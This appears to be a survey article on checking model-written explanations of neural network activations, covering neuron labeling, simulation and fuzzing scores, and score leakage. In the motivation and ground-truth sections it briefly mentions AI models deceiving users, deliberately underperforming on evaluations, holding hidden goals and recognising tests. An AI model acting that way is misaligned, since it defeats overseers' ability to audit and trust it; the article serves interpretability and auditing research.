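# Checking model-written explanations of neural network activations against ground truth

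## What would make a written explanation of an activation true?

For every word or fragment of a word that a language model reads, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers on the way to choosing the next word, and nobody can read those numbers directly. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to describe them in ordinary English. One model receives numbers from inside another model, or from inside a copy of itself, and writes down what they seem to stand for. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used such descriptions to audit a model for safety before releasing it, so it matters whether they are right. A language model can write a fluent, specific sentence about any list of numbers, and the sentence may be wrong.

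*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) gives the example of a single unit in a network described as "years between 2000 and 2003". If the description is true, the unit should become active wherever a text mentions one of those years, and nowhere else. The description is wrong if the unit stays inactive at "2001" or becomes active at "pizza".

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives a harder case. The researchers showed Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", and had a second model describe the activation at the end of that line. The description mentioned rabbits throughout. The researchers took this as a sign that Opus 4.6 already represented a plan to end the couplet on "rabbit" before it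 had written any of the second line. Rereading the first line can't test this claim, because the line doesn't mention a rabbit, and a plan isn't a quantity anyone can measure. Even a second line that ends on "rabbit" is weak evidence, since the model might have arrived at the word only when it got there. Testing the claim further requires changing the activation and seeing what happens to the rhyme.

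### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer takes this vector, mixes in information from earlier tokens and adds the result back to it. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

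An activation is the set of numbers that the network computes at one point in this process, here usually one vector for one token at one layer. Researchers often give the layer as a percentage of the network's depth. *Activation Oracles* (2025), for instance, collected vectors at 25, 50 and 75 percent. In the couplet, the vector belonged to the line break after "grab it". Later text could not have affected it, because these models process text from left to right.

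A neuron is a single unit inside a layer, with one activation value per token. Most neurons do not stand for a single concept, so they are not the natural things to describe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons respond to several different kinds of thing. Under the leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, which works because only a few concepts are present at any one time.

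To recover those directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation *h* as a weighted sum of directions from a long list:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Training pushes nearly all of the weights *f* to zero for any given activation. Each direction *d* is a feature, and its weight measures how active the feature is at that token. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training rewards the network only for rebuilding activations from few directions, not for making them understandable to people. Someone therefore has to name the directions afterwards. One sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 had 16 million of them, which is too many to name by hand.

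Auditors have a more pressing reason to want written explanations. Sharkey and colleagues note that testing only a model's inputs and outputs may miss dangerous behavior, such as deceiving users or deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. Auditors might catch such behavior by reading an explanation of the model's activations, provided the explanation is true.

### Labels, answers and free accounts

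A label, such as "days of the week", describes one unit across many texts. It predicts where the unit will become active in any text the model might read, so researchers can score it by how accurate those predictions are. Most labels cover only part of a unit's role, though. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish what activates a component from how the component then affects the rest of the network, and a label can be right about the causes but omit the effects.

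*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes activation oracles as language models given extra training to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. One such question, from *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), is "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" Each answer concerns a single activation, and the true answer may change from one token to the next.

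A free account also describes a single activation, but it doesn't answer a specific question. The model that writes it, called a verbalizer, receives the vector with a standing instruction to describe it. The rabbit description is a free account from a natural language autoencoder, whose verbalizer learns to write text that a partner model can use to rebuild the vector. A typical account has four or five short passages, with claims about genre, topic, exact wording and what is likely to come next. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, so Dingeto (2026) judges each one separately in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*.

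Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted claim is stronger evidence than an answer to a question. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English, and unprompted explanations of its activations mentioned Russian well before the reply began. If the researchers had asked an oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, the question itself would have suggested a plausible guess. However, unprompted explanations may leave out what an auditor needs to know.

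Each of these products should be informative as well as true. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, observes that whatever follows from a true account is also true, so "the model is processing text" is true of every activation. One of the paper's measures of informativeness is −log μ, where μ is the share of activations of which an account is true. An account that is true of every activation scores zero, and one that is true of a single activation in a thousand scores about 6.9, using natural logarithms. Adding detail tends to raise the score, but the added detail may be wrong.

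### Where an answer key can come from

The ground truth for a label is a set of measured activation values. An experimenter runs texts through the model, records the unit's activity and compares it with what the label predicts. The label's wording can still be ambiguous, since "between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2003. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* counts 2003 as included, and treats the label's meaning as a set of strings that an experimenter can test.

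A claim about what the model was reading is true if it matches the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their verbalizer on a passage about Korean historical records, and the explanation named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage did not mention. Anyone with the passage can catch this error. Such a fluent, specific falsehood is usually called a confabulation.

Experimenters can also choose the true answer in advance. Dingeto generated stories and marketplace scenes by filling the slots of a fixed template, so the true content was known exactly and no judge was needed. Others build the answer into the network itself. They compile a simple program into its weights, or train a model to pursue a hidden goal and then check whether an explanation reveals it.

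An intervention offers a different kind of check, because it tests what an explanation implies about behavior. Šekrst and Geld describe an example from earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5. When the model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature that seems to stand for Texas becomes active before the model answers "Austin". If that reading is right, replacing the Texas feature with one for California should change the answer to "Sacramento", and it does. This is a good test because a wrong reading could have failed it. One weakness is that the features belonged to a substitute network that imitates the original model, although the changed answer came from the original.

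No answer key exists for what a model believes or plans. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this for evaluation awareness, a model's representation that it is being tested. They cannot observe the underlying belief, so they can check only whether the explanations change when they make a prompt look more or less like a test. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state encoding only benchmark formatting would produce the same change. Denamganaï describes the difficulty more generally, distinguishing truths about the input, truths that the activation itself determines, and truths about the model's whole computation, including its plans and intentions. Someone who does not already know what the model knows can check only truths about the input, but overseers mostly care about the model's plans.

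### True of the input, encoded, or used

Suppose a verbalizer is given an activation from the Dallas question and writes "the text mentions Dallas". The prompt shows that this is true of the input, but the activation may not encode it, since a vector at one layer need not preserve every detail of what came before. Even if the activation does encode it, the model may not use it.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines encoding through mutual information, a measure of how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about some property. In practice, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the property from the vector. When an explanation leaves something out, Dingeto distinguishes a storage gap, where the content is missing from the activation, from a readout gap, where the content is present and the omission is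 the verbalizer's error.

Decoding a fact from an activation also doesn't prove that the model computed that fact. As Sion (2026) points out in *Before the Choice*, the full input to a deterministic model fixes every later activation, so an activation cannot contain information that was absent from the input. The question is how the model has organized that information and what it does with it. Sion gives the example of a maze described in text. A decoder might recover the route that the model did not take, but the prompt already contains enough information to work out that route. The decoder may have worked it out itself, and the model may never have computed it.

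A tiny network in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows how far encoding and use can come apart. It takes three numbers *i*, *j* and *k* and computes three intermediate values:

*a* = *i* + *j*, *b* = *i* + *j* + *k*, *c* = *k*

The output is 0·*a* + 1·*b* + 0·*c*. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, *a* is 5, *b* is 9 and *c* is 4, so the output is 9. The explanation "*a* holds the sum of the first two numbers" is correct, and a probe would confirm it every time. But changing *a* from 5 to 100 would leave the output at 9.

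So a successful probe provides no evidence either way about whether the model uses the information, as *Amnesic Probing* (2020) argued. That paper proposes removing the information and checking whether the model's behavior changes. According to a later refinement cited in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the removal must take out all of the targeted property and leave unrelated information alone, or the result is hard to interpret. We can test the label about years in a similar way, by giving the model "The year after 2023 is" but setting the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt names the year 2000. If the neuron carries the year in a way the model uses, the output should be 2001. If the model still answers 2024, the label has failed on this task, though the neuron might matter in another.

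A claim about an activation can also be true when the model is wrong about the world. "The model represents the user as Russian" could be correct even if the user who wrote in English was not Russian. Some philosophical accounts include the possibility of such errors in the definition of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's 2023 proposal that an activation represents a property only if it could in principle misrepresent it. The paper would drop this condition from the list of criteria, arguing that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. The possibility still matters to an auditor, because a model's mistakes about its situation are worth finding.

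### Right answers from the wrong place

An explanation can be true even if the verbalizer did not read the stated fact from the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) gives the example of a target model that processes a text about a person called Alice, and a verbalizer that has to name her country of origin from the target's activations. The activations may contain the country, and the verbalizer may read it from them. Or the verbalizer may recover only the input text, including Alice's name, and supply the country from its own training. Both routes produce the same correct answer, and they are especially hard to tell apart when the verbalizer is a copy of the target and has learned the same facts.

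Li and colleagues reserve the term privileged information for what one can learn by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it. Many of a verbalizer's correct answers may not meet this definition. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes a text-inversion confound, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and then answers from that text. The activation then serves only as an imperfect copy of the prompt, which the auditor already has. An oracle could also guess from the wording of the question alone. Telling these routes apart requires cases where they lead to different answers, such as when the target model is wrong about Alice and the verbalizer has the correct information.

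### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard terms for judging explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. They hold that human ratings can measure only plausibility, because people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

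An explanation can also be useful without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights the words that supposedly led to each of a model's decisions. When the model is right, the tool highlights random content words, and when it is wrong, random punctuation. People would soon learn to trust the model when the highlighting looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting would reveal nothing about how the model decides.

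They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, so they call for grading faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. That degree is still difficult to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers still rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, and that the conclusions drawn from them can vary across tasks and models.

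Papers use "faithfulness" in different senses. For Jacovi and Goldberg, it concerns the reasoning behind a prediction. Dingeto applies it to individual claims that are true of the activation and that the rebuilt activation depends on, and explicitly excludes the model's later computation. A claim that the activation at the end of the carrot line encodes "rabbit" could therefore pass Dingeto's test even if the model never used that information to choose its rhyme.

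## How do models label neurons and features, and how are the labels scored?

In May 2023 OpenAI released a written label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Its much larger model GPT-4 wrote the labels and helped score them. The method, from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), has three steps. An explainer model receives texts on which a neuron is active and writes a label. A simulator model uses only the label to predict how active the neuron will be at each token of other texts. A formula then scores the label by comparing the predictions with the real activations. Most later methods keep this outline but change the models or the scoring task.

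### Explain, simulate, score

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that the OpenAI researchers ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with its highest activations and gave them to GPT-4, with each token listed next to its activation. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of the pattern. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that the researchers chose the highest activations because these led to better labels than random excerpts did.

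For the simulation, GPT-4 received the label and a new excerpt, but no activations, and had to predict the neuron's activity at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the prediction as an average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the simulator gives each one. If the simulator gives 8 and 10 a probability of one half each, the prediction is 9.

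A neuron is inactive on most text, so a random sample of test excerpts may contain little activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix strongly activating excerpts with random ones. The random excerpts lower the scores of overly broad labels, because a simulator given such a label will predict activity where there is none.

### A simulation score worked out by hand

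The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations *a* and the simulated ones *s*, taken over all the test tokens:

*r* = Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*sᵢ* − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)² × Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)²]

Here *ā* and *s̄* are the two averages. The score is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and around 0 when the two have no linear relationship.

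A hypothetical neuron is strongly active at "Paris" and weakly active at "Lyon". Its label is "mentions of Paris", and the test text is "flights to Paris from Lyon". Both averages are 2.

| Token | Real | Predicted | Real minus average | Predicted minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flights | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| to | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Paris | 8 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| from | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
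| Lyon | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The products add up to 60. The squared differences add up to 48 for the real activations and 80 for the predicted ones, so the score is 60 / √(48 × 80), or about 0.97. The label's failure to cover Lyon barely lowers the score.

Multiplying every prediction by ten does not change the score, because correlation measures whether the predictions have the right pattern, regardless of their overall size. The prediction for "Paris" becomes 100, the products add up to 600, and the squared differences of the predictions add up to 8,000. The score is then 600 / √(48 × 8,000), which is again about 0.97.

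The relative sizes of the predictions do matter, however. If the label were "French cities" and the simulator predicted 10 for both Paris and Lyon, the score would fall to 0.79, even though the label picks out both tokens at which the neuron is active.

Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding test, which they called ablation scoring. They overwrote the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while GPT-2 was running, and measured how far this shifted the model's next-token probabilities. For comparison, they measured the shift from holding the neuron at its average value:

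ablation score = 1 − (average shift with simulated activations) / (average shift with the neuron's average activation)

A perfect simulation causes no shift and scores 1, while one that causes as much shift as the constant average scores 0. This test takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

### The results for GPT-2

Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". Human-written labels were better than GPT-4's. Scores fell in later layers and, according to Atkinson and Feucht, dropped sharply when the researchers tried the method on larger target models. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* later found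 problems even among the top-scoring labels.

Some of the failures came from the explainer. Scores improved when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its label after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Lee and colleagues cut the explainer's prompt to less than half its length by replacing the long column of tokens and numbers with the plain excerpt and a list of the excerpt's most active tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, this raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the average was around 0.12 under either prompt, with no significant difference.

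Other failures came from the choice of what to label. In one experiment, Bills and colleagues labeled directions in the activation space of layer 10 instead of single neurons. They started with a random direction, generated a label for it, adjusted the direction so that its activity better matched the simulated activity, and repeated the process. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of this gain is expected because the procedure optimizes the score it reports. Still, the result suggested that GPT-4 could write good labels if researchers gave it better units to label, and sparse autoencoders soon provided many candidates.

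### Detection and fuzzing

Simulating every feature of a large sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) also argued that simulation has the wrong emphasis. A feature may be active in fewer than 0.01 percent of contexts, so most of the variation in its activity is between "off" and "on", and a good label should first of all separate the texts that activate the feature from the rest.

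The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, read 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature, with the active tokens marked. One of its labels described words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. In detection, a judge model receives a label and several short texts, and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in each text. With the label about movement or change, the judge should accept "We needed to go back" and reject "baritone Christopher Dylan". The judge loses points for missing active texts and for accepting inactive ones, but it does not have to find the exact token.

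Fuzzing tests the tokens. The judge sees texts in which certain tokens are marked, and decides whether the marks are in the right places.

A label can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection, or the reverse. For example, a feature might be active at the word "of", but only in the names of universities. The label "the word 'of'" would do well on fuzzing, because the judge could tell a marked "of" from another marked word. It would do badly on detection, because nearly every text contains an "of". The label "texts about universities" would do well on detection but badly on fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both scores to check that a judge is right for the right reason.

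They also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels across 700 contexts. They estimated the costs below for scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B, using 100 texts per feature.

| Score | What the model must do | Cost | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict a number for every token | $3,600 in a single pass; $18,700 token by token | 0.60 |
| Detection | Accept or reject each text | $588 | 0.59 |
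| Fuzzing | Accept or reject the marked tokens | $676 | 0.69 |

The single-pass version of simulation needs the simulator's token probabilities, which the providers of leading closed models do not offer. A researcher without a local model would have to use the token-by-token version, which costs about 30 times as much as detection. EleutherAI, the research group behind the new scores, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with its pipeline, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. The cheaper scores agreed with people about as well as simulation did, or slightly better.

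Scoring methods that use less compute also made it possible to test labels on weak activations. Paulo and colleagues scored labels for over 500 features, testing each on 100 inactive texts and 100 active ones, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range. Labels based only on the strongest examples were concise and good for ruling out inactive texts, but they missed many of the weaker activations. Labels based on the whole range covered more activations but were sometimes too vague to be useful, a trade-off that a test on only the strongest examples would not have shown.

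Some features have no simple label based on the input. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model write words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it are hard to describe, and its detection score was only 0.6. They introduced intervention scoring for such features. It compares text the model writes normally with text it writes when the feature is altered, and measures how much more probability a scoring model assigns to the label given the altered text. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so a feature whose input label scores poorly may still have a role that can be described.

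Detection remains a common test. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which introduces a language model designed to have interpretable neurons, had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 random neurons. GPT-4o-mini then used each description to judge which of 20 unseen texts activated the neuron; ten did and ten did not. The average accuracy was 0.866, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The paper reports that this is 43 percent higher than the score for a conventional model of similar quality, which implies a score of about 0.61 for that model.

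### Purity

*FADE* (2025), an evaluation framework for labels, includes a purity score for how clearly a label separates active texts from inactive ones, which yes-or-no answers do not show. As *Semantic Regexes* (2025) implements it, a judge rates how well each text fits the label, from 0 to 2, and the texts are ranked from highest to lowest rating. Purity is the average precision of that ranking. For each text on which the feature is actually active, this metric takes the share of texts up to and including that one that are active, and then averages the shares.

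Suppose two of three texts are active. If they are ranked first and third, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and purity is about 0.83. If they are ranked first and second, purity is 1.

FADE combines purity with three other measures. Responsiveness tests whether text that activates the feature more strongly also matches the label better. Clarity tests whether a model can use the label to write new text that activates the feature. Faithfulness tests whether the label fits what the target model writes when researchers amplify or remove the feature. In FADE's experiments, methods that relied on a single measure, including simulation, often produced incomplete or misleading labels.

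### Training the explainer and the simulator

Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research organization, also used simulation, but they trained small models to do it, which took less compute. They labeled all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neurons in this model can take strongly negative as well as strongly positive values, so they gave each neuron one label for its positive values and one for its negative values.

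Their simulator was itself a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained to output a number from 0 to 10 for every token at once. It was fast enough to score many candidate labels per neuron, so the explainer could write 25 and the researchers could keep the best. The candidates' scores varied widely. For one neuron, the label "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

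The researchers also had the explainer, GPT-4o-mini, write 50 candidate labels for each of 2,000 neurons, and then trained it to produce the best one directly. Without this training, GPT-4o-mini would have needed about 150 attempts per neuron to match the trained version's results with 50. The whole project cost about 4.6 cents per neuron.

On 100 random neurons, the automatic labels scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's labels scored 0.55. The expert, a co-author of the paper, spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron and could use the simulator's scores to revise a label, which makes the comparison fairly strong. However, the simulator was trained on automatic labels and might have given higher scores to labels in that style. Choi and colleagues checked this by using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct without that training as the simulator, and the automatic labels still scored higher, 0.38 to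 0.34.

The same labels scored 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with another, so a simulation score depends on the simulator as well as the label. This makes progress since 2023 hard to measure. The average score in Bills and colleagues' study was 0.151, but the target model, the texts and the simulator have all changed since. Choi and colleagues also warn that a trained simulator may learn links between wording and activity that no human reader would see. They tested each neuron on 20 top-activating excerpts and five random ones, so their test barely covered weak activations.

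### Labels based on experiments

An explainer that sees only a fixed set of excerpts cannot test its guess. If every excerpt that activates a neuron mentions a dog in a park, the neuron might respond to dogs, to parks or only to both together. MAIA, a 2024 system for image models that Atkinson and Feucht describe, could run experiments before writing its label. It was an agent built on a version of GPT-4 that could read images, and it could generate a picture, edit it, measure the neuron's response and plan another experiment.

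MAIA's developers tested each label by having another model use the label to write prompts for two groups of pictures, one that should activate the neuron strongly and one unrelated to the label. If the label is good, the neuron's activation should differ greatly between the groups. Summarize and Score, a method from the same period, did this with text and expressed the difference in standard deviations of the unit's activity. Because the test texts are new, the label must predict activity that the explainer has not seen.

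Agents can also write several labels for one neuron. In *NeuronScope* (2026), several agents sort the texts that strongly activate a neuron into groups, one for each concept, and describe each group separately. A neuron with two unrelated triggers then gets two precise labels instead of a vague one that covers both.

### Goodfire's neuron descriptions

By late 2026, some researchers were arguing that neurons had never needed replacing. Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had started the 2023 labeling project at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He recalls that the OpenAI project found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable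 by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) have one main job, another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

Cammarata cautions that these shares depend on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He treats this as a single concept that grew, though someone reading only the texts might count two unrelated concepts.

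*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, tested the idea with labels on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its blocks of neurons for each token. The researchers first silenced the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in those blocks at every pass, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. This suggests that a label can leave out most weak activity without missing much that the model uses.

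They then traced which other neurons drive each neuron and how later parts of the network use its output. They grouped these patterns into modes, each representing one function of the neuron. One neuron mainly responds to Colorado but also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for the vast majority of their causal effect.

Research agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions, and Tigges and colleagues put these through four kinds of test:

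- **Detection.** A judge with the description predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95 percent accuracy against random text.
- **Mode classification.** The task is to sort a neuron's activations into its modes.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's activity token by token where it was strongly active. Putting these predictions in place of the neuron recovered 73 percent of the damage from removing it, as a share of the most that could be recovered.
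- **Input synthesis.** A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Like ablation scoring, the simulation test measures whether the predicted activations can replace the neuron's real ones. If removing a neuron did 10 units of damage and the best possible replacement undid 8 of them, a result of 73 percent would mean that the predictions undid about 5.8. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, though it covers only strong activations. The input synthesis result is also impressive, but a description could pass that test by capturing one trigger and missing the others. The 95 percent for detection is the weakest of the three figures, because random passages seldom resemble the ones that activate a neuron, so even an imprecise description can separate the two groups.

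### The replies to Goodfire

The replies in November 2026 mostly questioned how far the results extend. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praised the work but asked which texts it was based on. Safety researchers study a model's internals partly to anticipate its behavior in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions should also be accurate on gibberish, jailbreak prompts and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. The post also suggests checking whether a description predicts the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does.

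Another reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested the sparsity result on 23 open models by measuring how many neurons each model must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the required share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Someone explaining a single token in a larger model may therefore have many more descriptions to read, though this does not show that Goodfire's descriptions are wrong.

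In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic's fellowship program gave the most support to Goodfire's view of neurons, but they also found a gap in existing labels. They studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The label that Choi and colleagues' method gave this neuron describes when it activates and does not mention John.

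To choose neurons for practical use, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used each neuron's automatic label, the passages that activate it most and a readout of what it adds to the output. Neurons chosen this way generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that had been given extra training.

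## Can a label score well without being right?

Neuronpedia, a public website, stores labels for the features of many models and the results of fuzzing tests on those labels. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) used the stored results for 500 random features of GPT-2 small to compare the judges, which were language models that had read the labels, with a rule that doesn't use the labels. The rule answers "yes" if the center token of the text is marked and "no" otherwise. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, while the judges averaged 0.838 on the same items.

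Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correctly marked texts that a judge accepts and the share of wrongly marked texts that it rejects. Guessing scores 0.5. Here a judge could have scored higher than 0.838 by ignoring the labels, so a score of 0.838 is weaker evidence for them than it looks.

### How the answer leaks into the test

In a fuzzing test, the positive items have marks on the feature's active tokens, and the negative items are texts that don't activate the feature, with marks on arbitrary tokens. Neuronpedia's software cuts each activating text to 17 tokens around the point of highest activity, so the peak is at the ninth token in 91.3 percent of them, and that token nearly always gets a mark. For the negative items, the software picks positions with a random number generator that it resets every time, so the marks land on the same positions in text after text, and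 almost never on the ninth.

The number of marks also reveals the answer. Negative items have 3.6 marks on average and positive items have 1.9, and all of a feature's negative items have the same number. A rule that rejects every text with exactly that number of marks scored 0.969.

The stored results include the texts, the activations and the judges' verdicts, but not the marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had run. The counting rule's score of 0.969 is safer because that rule doesn't use the marks' positions. The center rule's 0.979 depends on where the marks in the negative items fell. When Chen assumed random positions for those marks, the center rule scored 0.880 and beat the judges on only 523 of 1,001 runs.

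The leak takes different forms in other setups. Neuronpedia's newer runs on a Gemma model use long texts where the peak can be anywhere. The center rule drops to 0.552 on these runs, but the counting rule reaches 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the judges (on only 12 features). The current version of EleutherAI's scoring software always marks one particular position in its negative items. It also reuses a random seed, so the explainer has already seen 10 of each feature's 50 test texts. Detection shows the judge unmarked texts, so the rules about marks don't apply to it.

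It isn't clear that the judges used any of this. Chen found only 16 items per judge on which the center mark pointed to the wrong answer, and the judges got nearly all of them right. But their accuracy was somewhat higher on features where the counting rule did well. The judges may have answered from the labels, but we can't tell from their scores.

### What a rule can score without the label

Chen gives an upper limit for any rule that looks only at the marks:

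BA ≤ ½(1 + TV)

BA is balanced accuracy. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between positive and negative items in how often any given set of mark patterns occurs. For example, in items built with EleutherAI's software, the telltale position is marked in every negative item and in 4.3 percent of positive ones. The difference is 0.957, so a rule that looks only at this position can reach a balanced accuracy of at most ½(1 + 0.957), or about 0.978. Answering "yes" whenever the position is unmarked, and "no" otherwise, reaches this limit.

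If the marks had the same distribution in negative and positive items, TV would be 0 and no such rule could beat guessing. Chen proposes building the items this way but has not yet done so.

Simulation scores have a similar problem. OpenAI's published data from 2023 list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first. Chen tried a rule that predicts activity at every token of those five texts and none anywhere else. On 400 neurons, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts, so it couldn't have used this rule, and Chen thought of the rule only after looking at the data. Still, predictions can beat GPT-4's score by identifying which texts are active, without identifying which tokens in them are.

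A simulation score can be split into a part earned within texts and a part earned between them:

*r* = *W* × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − θ²) + *B* × η × θ

*W* is the correlation between predicted and real activations after subtracting each text's average. *B* is the correlation between the predicted and real averages. η² is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between texts, and θ² is the same share for the predictions. A predictor that gives every token its text's true average activation has *B* = 1 and θ = 1, so the first term is zero and the score is η. On OpenAI's data, η averages 0.288, well above what GPT-4 achieved.

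The split matters when comparing simulators. Chen also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Given GPT-4's labels, Jev scored 0.197 on the same neurons, 0.037 higher than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that lead came from the between-text part of the score, so Jev was mainly better at telling which texts would activate a neuron and only slightly better at finding the tokens.

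### A test that only the label can pass

To remove the position cue, Chen cut 64-token passages from ordinary web pages. Each of the 49 features normally had five passages that activated it, with the peak at a random position, and five random passages. A rule that always predicted the center token now scored 0.003. Always predicting the best single position, chosen using the correct answers, scored only 0.015.

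On these passages Jev scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 when each feature was given another feature's label. Most of the 0.331 came from ranking tokens within a passage. Chen had computed these activations for the study, so they could not have been in Jev's training data. The gap between the two scores is therefore good evidence that the labels contained information about the features and that Jev used it.

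The open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also scored higher with the real labels (0.194) than with shuffled ones (0.019). But it did not clearly beat a rule that scored 0.171 by using the true activations to pick the best position for each feature.

Jev scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's own excerpts, and did better on them than on the web passages for 44 of the 49 features. The two sets also differ in length and in their mix of active and inactive texts, so the leak may not explain the whole drop. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens in Neuronpedia's excerpts activate a feature, and a version that never saw a label still reached 83 percent of the full model's score on new features.

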